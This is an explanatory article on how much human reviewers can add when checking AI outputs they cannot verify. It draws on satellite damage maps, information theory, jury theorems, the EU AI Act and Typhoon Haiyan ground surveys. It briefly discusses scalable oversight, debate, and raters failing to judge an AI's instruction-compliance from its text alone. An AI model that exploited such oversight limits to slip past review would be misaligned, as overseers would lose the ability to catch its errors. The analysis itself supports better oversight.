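# Human oversight of AI outputs when reviewers cannot check ground truth

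## What reviewers can and cannot see

Human oversight of AI outputs means having people examine what an AI system produces and approve, correct or reject it before anyone acts on it. Researchers regard this review as key to overseeing any AI system, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents. Reviewing is simple when the reviewer can look up the right answer, but often the reviewer has to decide without being able to do so.

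Suppose an AI system compares two satellite images of a town, one from before a war and one from last week, and marks a house as destroyed. Nobody can enter the town, so an analyst must approve or reject the mark using the two images. An aid agency will plan its spending on the result. This example is invented, but such cases are ordinary. Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026) reports that after the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, Catholic Relief Services and a local partner used an AI damage-mapping tool named HASTE to choose where to send help. In Gaza, the United Nations Satellite Centre had used satellite images to count 192,812 damaged or possibly damaged structures by July 2025. UN-Habitat's *UNOSAT Comprehensive Building Damage Assessments* explains that an automatic rule labelled 31,429 of them "possibly damaged" because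 they stood within 75 metres of a crater or 15 metres of a damaged building.

### How a mark can be wrong

The ground truth is the actual state of the house, as an adequate on-site inspection would establish it. It exists even if nobody inspects the house. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the same idea in a mathematical model of a person questioning a language model, in which every statement under review is either true or false and neither party can look up which.

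In a closed town, anyone scoring the AI will usually have to compare its outputs with somebody else's judgement. Reference labels are labels that a scorer treats as correct, whether or not they match the ground truth. If the analyst's own marks are the reference labels and the AI matches 92 per cent of them, that figure does not show how often either of them is right. Careful researchers acknowledge this limit. In *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, "correctness" means agreement with labels from human coders, who may themselves have erred. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compares AI comments on computer architecture papers with human reviewers' comments, which it treats as ground truth while conceding that they are subjective and vary between reviewers. For one paper, the team could not get the original review and reconstructed it from their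 own rebuttal.

The mark on the house could be wrong for two reasons. One is a reading error, where the AI misreads evidence that, read well, shows the right answer. For example, it might mistake a long shadow for a collapsed wall when a good analyst looking at the same image would see an intact roof. The other is an evidence error, where the evidence is missing, outdated, too coarse or false, so even a perfect reader would go wrong. For example, rubble from next door might cover the roof, so that anyone viewing the image at this resolution would see a ruin.

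Whether a mistake is an evidence error or a reading error depends on the evidence available to the reviewer. If the analyst had a sharper image that showed the edge of the roof through the rubble, the same mistake about the house would be a reading error instead of an evidence error.

Two rates describe the analyst's review of a large batch of marks. The catch rate is the share of wrong marks that the analyst flags or corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of right marks that the analyst flags or changes. Neither rate means much alone, since an analyst who rejects every mark scores 100 per cent on both. Calculating either one requires knowing which marks were wrong, and nobody can check that while the town is closed.

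### What the reviewer has to go on

Some reviewers see only the AI's output, such as a red dot on a map, perhaps with a confidence score beside it. An analyst in this position can catch a ruined house marked in the middle of a lake, or two marks that contradict each other, but little else. A written explanation from the AI is of limited help because it is also output. Zhang and colleagues note that a plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and they cite fact-checking research in which explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. An explanation is useful when it directs the analyst to something checkable, such as the north-east corner of the roof, but the analyst needs the image to check it.

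An analyst who opens the image has the same evidence as the AI, and so can catch reading errors but not evidence errors. When the image itself is misleading, even an analyst who reads it perfectly will approve the wrong mark. A partial exception is an image with a visible defect, such as cloud, blur or a date before the latest bombardment. An analyst who notices the defect can decline to approve the mark. This is worth doing, but it establishes only that the mark lacks support, and an analyst who declines every mark under cloud will hold back correct marks along with wrong ones.

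Reviewers are best placed when they have independent evidence, meaning evidence that the AI did not use and that does not share the faults of the evidence it did use. A photograph from the street or a phone call to a neighbour who stayed would qualify. A reviewer can easily mistake a newspaper report that the house is gone for independent evidence when the reporter relied on the same satellite image as the AI, in which case an error in the image could appear in both accounts.

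A second source may also be only partly independent of the first. *Satellite imagery offers an expensive window into war damage in S. Lebanon* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that displaced people in southern Lebanon pay between 200 and 500 dollars for a single high-resolution image of homes they cannot reach, and that some buy images from several dates to compare them. A newer image is more up to date but is still taken from directly above, so a house with a sound roof and burnt-out rooms will look sound on every date. *Se si spengono i satelliti* (Columbro, 2026) reports that imagery for such checks has become scarcer during the war in Iran.

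### No evidence, or no way to use it

The analyst in the example cannot check the mark because nobody has the evidence, so more training or a month of free time would not help.

Many other reviewers have the evidence in front of them but lack the skill or time to use it. A long mathematical proof contains everything a sufficiently able and patient reader needs to decide whether it is valid. A skilled reader can learn much about what a large program does from its source code. A specialist question in medicine or law may have a well-documented answer that a generalist could not recognise. Zhang and colleagues observe that verifying a long proof in one pass may exceed a reviewer's attention, knowledge or available time, while comparing two entries in a schedule is easy.

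In their schedule example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser has no time to check all J requirements, such as whether a speaker is free at a given hour or a room is available, so she picks one at random and compares it with the records. If the schedule contains a conflict, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, however persuasively the AI defends the schedule. If J = 200 and there is one conflict, a single check has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it. Two hundred random checks, with repeats allowed, find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/200)^200, or about 63 per cent. An organiser who checks all 200 requirements without error is certain to find it.

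By running all 200 checks, the organiser can be certain that the schedule matches the fixed records of speakers and rooms. But if those records list the wrong room, a schedule can pass every check and still put two talks in one place. The organiser then lacks the ground truth, as the damage analyst did from the start.

In AI safety research, scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. These methods were developed mainly to address shortages of skill and time, and none of the formulations below concerns a fact that nobody has recorded. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to use limited human oversight effectively, which concerns time. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as how to supervise systems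 that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes tasks beyond the competence of any single expert.

Caution is therefore warranted in applying these methods to the closed town. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who assesses their arguments rather than the underlying task (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Two able debaters might well get the analyst to notice the shadow, but they cannot show what is under the rubble if the image does not show it. *Comprehension Audits* also reports no known documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production.

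Many reviewers lack both time and usable evidence. An analyst who must approve ten thousand marks by evening has too little time to read the clear images, and some of the other images are too coarse to be worth reading.

### Agreement and accuracy

An organisation that cannot measure accuracy can still measure how often its reviewers approve the AI's outputs. A high approval rate should not be taken as reassurance, as the invented numbers below show. The AI has marked 1,000 houses as either destroyed or standing, and the analyst approves or reverses each mark.

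| | Analyst approves | Analyst reverses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's mark is right | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| AI's mark is wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 962 | 38 | 1,000 |

The AI marked 900 of the 1,000 houses correctly. The analyst reversed 20 of the 100 wrong marks, a catch rate of 20 per cent, and 18 of the 900 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. The analyst and the AI therefore agreed on 96.2 per cent of the houses, and the review raised the number of correct marks from 900 to 902.

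A much better analyst might reverse 90 of the 100 wrong marks, with the same false alarm rate as the first. The finished map would then be correct for 972 houses. Agreement with the AI would drop to 89.2 per cent, so ranking the two analysts by agreement would put the worse one first.

This does not mean the organisation should look for analysts who disagree a lot. In the closed town, it can see only the bottom row of the table, 962 approvals and 38 reversals. If all 38 reversals were corrections, the map would be 93.8 per cent right; if all were new mistakes, it would be 86.2 per cent right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends that organisations study individual cases alongside the rates.

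Agreement between the analyst and the AI can be good evidence if their errors are independent. If each judged 90 per cent of the houses correctly and their errors were independent, both would be right 81 per cent of the time and both wrong 1 per cent of the time. A mark they agreed on would then be right in 81 cases out of 82, or nearly 99 per cent. In the table, the marks that the analyst approved are right just under 92 per cent of the time, barely better than the AI unaided. The gap comes from correlated errors, which are mistakes that two judges make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Two readers of the same bad image will make them, and so will an analyst who defers to the AI. A second AI may be no better as a check, and *Beyond accuracy* does not count agreement among its model configurations as independent evidence because they all came from one model family.

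### Why the law asks for a reviewer

A reviewer may add little, but people still insist on having one, partly because reviewers catch some reading errors and partly because somebody has to be able to refuse or stop the machine. Both ideas appear in Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which defines the purpose of human oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

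The article covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that the Act defines by product and by use. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables its overseers to do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
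- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- halt the system with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

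These requirements are sensible, but they concern the overseer's understanding of the system, state of mind and power to intervene, and do not mention evidence about the case in hand. A court might read a requirement for evidence into the article's opening words, which call for systems that people can oversee "effectively", but the list does not state one. If two officers separately confirm a match against the same blurred photograph, any flaw in the photograph affects both checks. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists evidence among the things reviewers need, along with expertise, time, authority and organisational protection, and uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control without the substance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the provision on automation bias. They argue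 that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty of awareness would be difficult to enforce.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

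Article 2 of the Act, set out in full in Mishcon's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The accompanying recital adds that a military system used for humanitarian or civilian purposes comes back within scope. An army in the Union that used the damage map to plan its next strikes would therefore have no duties to its analyst under Article 14, but an aid agency there using the same software would fall under the Act, and under Article 14 if its use counted as high-risk. Military reviewers are already under severe time pressure. In the foreword to McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard's *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (2026), Jan Egeland writes that AI systems can generate potential targets faster than people can accurately validate them.

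## The most a review can add

The AI Act calls for effective oversight, but the evidence limits what any overseer can achieve, and information theory can quantify that limit. In this argument, T is the truth about whether a house is destroyed or standing, E is the evidence (here, the satellite image), and R is the reviewer's verdict.

The state of the house (T) affects the image (E), which affects the reviewer's verdict (R). If the reviewer has no other way of learning about the house, R depends on T only through E, so the three form a Markov chain, written T → E → R. Among houses whose images look exactly alike, some are standing and some are destroyed, but the reviewer's verdicts on the two groups will differ only by chance.

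### The data processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the standard definition:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the house before anyone hears the verdict, and H(T|R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are usually measured in bits. For a yes-or-no question where one answer has probability p, the uncertainty is H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). If half the houses in the town are destroyed, this is 1 bit per house. A verdict that is always right removes the whole bit, and a coin toss removes none. A verdict that is right for 90 per cent of destroyed houses and 90 per cent of standing ones removes 0.53 bits, leaving H₂(0.1), or 0.47 bits.

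The data processing inequality states that, in any such chain,

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;E)

In words, the verdict cannot carry more information about the house than the image does. Xie's *Lecture 4*, from a course at Duke University, proves this by splitting the information that the image and the verdict jointly carry in two different ways:

I(T;E,R) = I(T;E) + I(T;R|E) = I(T;R) + I(T;E|R)

The term I(T;R|E) is the information about the truth that the verdict adds for someone who already has the image, and in the chain it is zero. Since I(T;E|R) cannot be negative, I(T;E) is at least as large as I(T;R). The two are equal only if the verdict preserves everything in the image that bears on the truth.

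A limit in bits also implies a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, show that for a yes-or-no question with even odds, the error rate P must satisfy H₂(P) ≥ 1 − I(T;R), and therefore H₂(P) ≥ 1 − I(T;E). Suppose the images point to the right answer for 94 per cent of houses of either kind, and nothing in them shows which houses make up the other 6 per cent. Each image then carries about 0.67 bits, and the minimum error rate is 6 per cent for any person, group or present or future AI system using these images.

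### Reviewers who see less or know more

If a reviewer sees only the AI's output, A, the chain becomes T → E → A → R, and the limit tightens to I(T;R) ≤ I(T;A). The reviewer cannot recover information about T that the output leaves out.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies the inequality to people who judge, from an AI's text alone, whether it followed instructions about how to work. In a small sample, nine raters correctly identified none of 15 compliant responses and agreed with each other little more than chance would produce. The limit no longer applies once a rater can see the log of the tools the AI used. A small classifier that read such logs reached 98.3 per cent detection on 288 test sessions, a result the paper treats as preliminary. Asking the AI to reflect for longer is no substitute for the logs. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the same inequality to language models that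 build each round of answers on the last. Information about the original evidence cannot increase from round to round unless some step goes back to the evidence.

Many reviewers also know things that appear in neither the image nor the output. If K stands for this background knowledge, the verdict depends on the truth through E and K together, and the limit rises:

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;E,K)

The knowledge raises the limit by I(T;K|E), the information it adds for someone who already has the image. K may be uninformative without the image. For example, remembering that a house always had a rust-brown roof doesn't tell an analyst whether the house survived, but it may help them recognise a brown patch in the image as roof and not rubble. Xie gives a similar example with two independent coin tosses. Seeing the second toss reveals nothing about the first on its own, but it gives half a bit about the first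 to someone who already knows the total number of heads.

When outcomes eventually become known, researchers can test whether experts use information that a risk score lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, for whom a standard risk score uses nine facts. They paired patients who matched on all nine and checked how swapping the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge within each pair would have changed the accuracy of those decisions. Among 1,000 pairs, the swap would have made the decisions worse in 42 and better in 2. The doctors evidently used something outside the nine facts. They may, for example, have asked whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score omits.

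Yet the doctors' decisions were right for only 55 per cent of patients, while a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 7 was right for 79 per cent. An expert can have useful private knowledge and still be less accurate than a simple score. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) therefore measures a person's contribution by how much the best achievable result improves when their decisions are added to the AI's predictions, regardless of which is more accurate alone. Neither method can be used in the closed town, because both require outcomes to compare with the decisions.

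### What a better reader can still find

A reviewer may be able to learn more from the image than the AI did, up to the limit set by the inequality. The AI's output is also derived from the image, so I(T;A) is at most I(T;E), and a better reader could recover some or all of any difference. If an AI is wrong about 10 per cent of the houses when the images would permit an error rate of 6 per cent, its output conveys 0.53 of the available 0.67 bits.

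Standard information theory also assumes a reader of unlimited ability. For a long mathematical proof, I(T;E) is as large as it can be, so the inequality places no useful limit on the review, even if few reviewers could follow the proof. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a different quantity, the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. Processing can increase this quantity, in violation of the data processing inequality. Sharpening the contrast of a satellite image adds nothing to I(T;E), but it may let an analyst see the edge of a roof. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what bounded observers can learn from data, and *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) treats the difference between what data contain and what an observer can extract as a basic limit on scientific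 inference with machine learning.

Better tools, more training and more time can all bring a verdict's accuracy closer to the limit set by the reviewer's evidence and background knowledge. Only new evidence or new background knowledge can raise that limit. Extra layers of checking do not raise it. In *Odds Law*, a mathematical treatment of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, Aksu (2026) proves that no series of checkers working from the same evidence can beat the best single decision based on that evidence.

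### A thousand labels

Suppose again that an AI mislabels 100 of 1,000 houses, with 60 evidence errors and 40 reading errors. A reviewer examines the same images, corrects 70 per cent of the reading errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of the 900 correct labels. That makes 28 corrections and 18 new mistakes, so the number of wrong labels falls from 100 to 90.

Now the reviewer gets a second source, perhaps photographs from the street, which exposes half the evidence errors and raises no false alarms. The reviewer corrects 30 more mistakes, leaving 60.

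| | Evidence errors left | Reading errors left | Right labels spoiled | Total wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer with the same image | 60 | 12 | 18 | 90 |
| Same reviewer with a second source | 30 | 12 | 18 | 60 |
| Perfect reader of the image | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Perfect reader with a second source | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The ordinary reviewer with street photographs does as well as a perfect reader without them. An agency choosing between training its analysts for a year and hiring local photographers should know its own version of the 60–40 split, which it can learn only by inspecting sites on the ground. If 95 of the 100 mistakes were reading errors, training would be the better choice.

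The example also shows how a catch rate can mislead. This reviewer catches 28 of 100 wrong labels, which sounds careless, but those 28 are 70 per cent of what anyone could have found in the images. (The arithmetic is slightly harsh on the reviewer. Someone who reverses 2 per cent of right labels would probably also reverse one or two of the evidence errors by accident.)

### When overriding helps

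On a yes-or-no question, whenever the reviewer and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the reviewer overrides the AI on d labels and is right in a share q of them. The number of right labels then changes by

qd − (1 − q)d = (2q − 1)d

Overriding helps only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements (q > 1/2). In the thousand-label example, the reviewer who sees only the image overrides 46 labels and is right about 28 of them (61 per cent), for a net gain of 10 correct labels.

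The same rule can be written in terms of the catch rate c, the false alarm rate f and the AI's accuracy a. The review corrects a share c(1 − a) of all labels and spoils a share fa, so it helps only if

c/f > a/(1 − a)

For review to help when an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer's catch rate must be more than 9 times their false alarm rate. At 99 per cent, it must be more than 99 times. A reviewer whose skills stay the same can therefore go from helping to harming as the AI improves.

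Real reviewers can fall well short of this. In the experiments of *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people disagreed with 28.7 per cent of a machine's wrong recommendations and 9.5 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of about 3. On a yes-or-no task, reviewers with those rates would help only if the machine were right less than about 75 per cent of the time. In the example of the thousand labels, they would correct about 29 mistakes and add about 86, raising the total from 100 to 157. In an animal-identification task, participants rejected more of the abnormal mistakes (28.4 per cent) than of the normal-looking ones (15.4 per cent).

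The rule also helps explain how two seemingly conflicting findings can both be true. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff screening calls to a child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow an algorithm when the risk score on their screen was wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites that result but concludes from the wider literature that people typically make the wrong decision about when to depart from an algorithm. The first finding requires only that c be larger than f, while a net gain requires c to be more than a/(1 − a) times f.

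A reviewer between those two thresholds is still useful, provided that an objection does not automatically reverse the label. With the rates from *Misplaced Trust* and an AI that is 90 per cent accurate, a quarter of the labels that reviewers object to would be wrong, compared with a tenth of all labels. Reversing every label they object to would add more errors to the map than it removed, but their objections would still be a good way to choose which houses to photograph.

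Averages can also hide differences between reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges often override algorithms and that some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. An organisation could let only such reviewers override the AI if it could estimate q for each reviewer.

The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose that, for an agency, missing a destroyed house is four times as bad as wrongly listing a standing one. Changing "standing" to "destroyed" is then worthwhile if 4q > 1 − q, which is true when the reviewer is right more than 20 per cent of the time. Weighting mistakes this way is probably fairer to the emergency doctors, who admitted 86 per cent of their patients when only about 42 per cent turned out to need it. They admitted 99 per cent of the patients who went on to have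 a bad outcome, compared with 73 per cent under the more accurate rule. On questions with more than two answers, the reviewer and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, so overriding helps if the reviewer is right in more of the disagreements than the AI is.

### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Agreement can also mislead a reviewer. An analyst who leans towards "destroyed" and then learns that the AI chose the same label may feel much surer, although both judged from the same grey patch. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. People treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they know when the two share evidence. In their mathematical model, counting the shared evidence twice can make a person decide worse with an informative AI than without it. If the overlap in evidence is large enough, the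 assisted person never outperforms the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

Adding a second human reviewer raises the same problem. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share m of the errors, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always miss the same ones. The covariance of the two misses is the probability that both miss minus m². It also equals ρ times the variance of a single miss, which is m(1 − m). Therefore

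P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, adding the second reviewer cuts the share missed to 9 per cent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the share falls only to 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or 21.6 per cent.

Reviewers' misses can be this highly correlated even when neither reviewer is lazy or copies the other. In the thousand-label example, a reviewer with only the image misses all 60 evidence errors and 12 of the 40 reading errors, or 72 per cent overall. If a second, equally skilled reviewer reads the same images independently, both will miss the 60 evidence errors and, on average, 3.6 of the reading errors, for a joint miss rate of 63.6 per cent. If their misses were independent across all 100 errors, the joint rate would be 0.72², or about 52 per cent. The formula then gives a ρ of 0.58, all of it due to the shared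 images.

The number of wrong labels also depends on how the organisation combines the two verdicts. If either reviewer's objection is enough to reverse a label, two independent reviewers leave only 3.6 reading errors but wrongly reverse nearly 36 correct labels. That brings the total to 99 wrong labels, compared with 90 for one reviewer. If both must object, the total is 81. With a correlation of 0.6 between the reviewers in both their catches and their false alarms, the totals are 94 and 86 respectively. Both rules still leave well over the 60 wrong labels that one reviewer leaves with a second source.

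### Large panels and the Condorcet jury theorem

The idea that a group of fallible judges can be more reliable than any one of them goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each juror has the same probability p of being right about a yes-or-no question, p is more than one half, and the jurors' votes are independent given the truth. Then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven 92 per cent. If p is below one half, larger juries do worse.

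Independence is the demanding part. When n judges have a correlation of ρ between each pair, the share of them who are right varies from case to case as much as it would for a smaller number of independent judges. Aksu finds that number by setting the two variances equal:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. As the panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at this correlation no panel is worth more than two independent judges. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges are worth about ten.

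The effective number describes how much the vote fluctuates, but it does not determine how accurate a large panel's majority will be, because that depends on what makes the errors correlate. Suppose cloud lowers every analyst's accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent. Their errors will be correlated, but the majority of a large enough panel will still be right in any weather. If cloud instead lowers their accuracy to 40 per cent, a large panel's majority will be wrong about most cloudy images, and adding analysts will make this more certain. Aksu proves in general that, as the panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that shared circumstances push its members' accuracy below one half.

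Earlier extensions of Condorcet's theorem covered jurors who follow an opinion leader or share a school of thought. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) report that these models generally kept Condorcet's conclusion as long as the correlation was not too high, although the majority approached certainty more slowly. Their own model, in which votes are independent given the evidence but not given the truth, changes that conclusion. They give the example of an innocent person's hair blowing onto a crime scene. Someone who knows that the defendant is innocent and sees the first ten jurors vote "guilty" will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way.

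They assume that each juror is more likely than not to read any given body of evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its majority almost always reaches the ideal reading, but its chance of being right approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In the thousand-label example, if the images point the right way for every house except the 60, that probability is 94 per cent. Adding competent analysts without limit would remove every reading error and false alarm but still leave 60 wrong labels. The majority's chance of being right would approach 100 per cent, as in Condorcet's theorem, if each new juror brought a separate item of evidence, as ten neighbours would if each had seen the house from a different street.

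Dietrich and List also calculate how confident a unanimous verdict should make us. Suppose a house is equally likely to be destroyed or standing, and the images indicate the correct state for 94 per cent of destroyed houses and 94 per cent of standing ones. However many analysts agree that the house is destroyed, the probability that they are right never rises above 94 per cent. An agency that required 95 per cent certainty before paying to rebuild could not reach it by adding analysts, even if they all agreed.

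## What ground surveys revealed about labels made from images

The thousand-label example assumed that 60 of the AI's 100 wrong labels were evidence errors and 40 were reading errors. To measure that split for a real map, inspectors have to visit buildings already labeled from images, and then someone has to re-examine the images to see whether they showed enough to avoid the mistakes. Such visits are seldom possible in wars, but after storms and earthquakes roads reopen within weeks, and inspectors have checked labels on the ground a few times since 2010. Most of those labels came from people rather than AI, but both are limited by what the images show.

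### Typhoon Haiyan

When Typhoon Haiyan hit the central Philippines in November 2013, aid agencies needed to know where the damage was worst. According to the American Red Cross's *Typhoon Haiyan (Yolanda) Interim Report* (2014), more than 1,700 volunteers responded by editing OpenStreetMap, a free online map that anyone can change. Part of their work was to use satellite images to label buildings as undamaged, damaged or destroyed. The Red Cross and REACH, a humanitarian research body, then sent surveyors to inspect the buildings in person. IMPACT Initiatives' *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (2014) gives the full results.

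The team picked five municipalities where volunteers had labelled many buildings and added a sixth, Carles, as a control. In each, it randomly chose groups of buildings from the denser settlements, 1,340 buildings in all. The surveyors' maps showed every building as a plain rectangle with an ID number, so the volunteers' labels could not influence the surveyors. They put each building in one of four categories: no damage, partial damage, major damage or completely destroyed. Partial damage, such as a broken window, rarely shows from above, so the team counted it as a match for the label "undamaged".

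Volunteers and surveyors agreed on only 36 per cent of the buildings.

| | Volunteers' labels | Ground survey |
|---|---:|---:|
| Destroyed | 33% | 14% |
| Major damage | 29% | 39% |
| Partial damage or none | 38% | 47% |

Sixteen per cent of the buildings that volunteers had labelled "destroyed" really were. Another 43 per cent had major damage, 25 per cent had partial damage and 15 per cent had none. Half of the buildings labelled "undamaged" had major damage or worse. The published percentages imply that about 17 per cent of the buildings labelled "undamaged" were destroyed, roughly the same share as among those labelled "destroyed".

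The American Red Cross judged the volunteers more favourably, writing that they "did a reasonably good job of identifying affected buildings". This assessment is fair if any damage counts, since 84 per cent of the buildings labelled "destroyed" had some damage. But the labels were right only a little over half the time about whether a building had major damage or worse, which is about as often as answering yes for every building would have been.

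### A second look at the same images

The researchers then examined satellite images, taken before and after the storm, of buildings that volunteers had labelled "undamaged" but surveyors had found heavily damaged or destroyed. They chose ten of these buildings at random for the interim report and 25 for the final one. In nearly all cases, the volunteers had mislabelled the building because it appeared undamaged in the image. In a few others, the image was too blurred to judge. Two buildings were plainly damaged, but neither had the tag that marked a building as reviewed, so the volunteers had probably skipped them. According to a footnote, 20 per cent of the reviewed tags were volunteer errors that the imagery does not explain.

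This is a rare direct measurement of how much a second look can add. It suggests that about four fifths of the missed damage was due to evidence errors, so a perfect reader of the same images would have recovered about 20 of every 100 missed buildings. A reviewer like the one in the thousand-label example, who caught 70 per cent of the reading errors, would have recovered about 14.

The samples are tiny, though, and IMPACT Initiatives does not state whether the 20 per cent means two buildings out of ten or five out of 25. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 6 to 51 per cent in the first case and 9 to 39 per cent in the second. The reviewers also saw the volunteers' red, yellow or green labels and knew that the surveyors had found damage. Seeing the labels may have inclined them to agree with the volunteers, while knowing about the damage may have helped them see signs of it that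 a fresh reader would miss.

The review covered only missed damage, not the buildings that volunteers had wrongly called destroyed. A second reader might have corrected a larger share of those. The report recommends training, entry tests and a proper validation process, and predicts that they would greatly improve accuracy. They may do so for the false "destroyed" labels, but the review suggests that better readers could correct only about a fifth of the missed damage.

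Changing the labels would also have helped. The organisers had told volunteers to leave a building's tag unchanged if the image was unclear. The unchanged tag meant only that a building existed, but the analysis counted it as "undamaged", even when volunteers had been unable to tell. The American Red Cross recommended a separate tag for inconclusive imagery. With that tag, an aid agency would at least know which houses nobody had been able to judge.

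### How far to trust the surveyors

The surveyors were local university students with some training but not necessarily any background in construction. They started 20 days after the typhoon, while the volunteers had labelled buildings 7 to 10 days after it. Some owners may have made repairs in between, which could explain some of the false "destroyed" labels but not the damage the volunteers missed, since the surveyors could still see it.

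The grading rules were also a problem. For some types of house with concrete columns and block walls, the surveyors' guidance classed a missing roof as minor damage. A volunteer who correctly saw that such a house had lost its roof and labelled it "damaged" could therefore be counted as wrong.

Other problems probably made the volunteers look more accurate than they were. The American Red Cross reports that 374 structures, 19.8 per cent of those in the survey, were not on the map, so they were not counted as mistakes. Some were shelters too small to see, and others were buildings that the storm had reduced to their foundations. The team also lost several hundred records because surveyors copied ten-digit ID numbers incorrectly.

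### Tacloban and the news

Earlier studies had mostly found that labels made from overhead images missed damage, so the surplus of "destroyed" labels needed another explanation. The researchers suspected that news coverage, which was heaviest for Tacloban City, led volunteers to expect devastation there and to label buildings as damaged even when the image was unclear.

The report gives an overestimation figure of 92 per cent for Tacloban, between 56 and 76 per cent for most of the other municipalities, and zero for Carles. It describes the Tacloban figure as a share of all overestimation, which cannot be right because the figures add up to more than 100 per cent. Each figure is more likely the percentage of that municipality's errors that overstated the damage.

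The comparison does not isolate the effect of the news, because Tacloban was also the most densely built area in the study, and accuracy was 26 per cent in urban areas compared with about 40 per cent elsewhere. In Carles, volunteers checked a map of the buildings against pre-storm images before they looked for damage, and they worked three weeks after the storm, when press attention had faded. Their labels were still only 39 per cent accurate.

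If the media effect is real, it matters for choosing reviewers. A reviewer who had watched the same reports would have been inclined to confirm the false "destroyed" labels, some of which a reviewer judging only the image could have caught. Knowing that a city is in ruins does not help a reviewer pick out which houses are still standing.

Some mappers thought the test was unfair. In a mailing-list exchange reproduced in Sambale's *Interim Report* (2014), Pierre Béland asked whether professionals would have done significantly better with the same images, and argued that the aim had been to find zones of heavy damage, not to grade single houses. Labels that are unreliable for houses can still be useful for zones if the mistakes are similar everywhere and roughly cancel out. But in the Philippines, volunteers overstated damage in Tacloban and never in Carles, so comparing the two places would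 have exaggerated the difference between them.

### Haiti and Cohen's kappa

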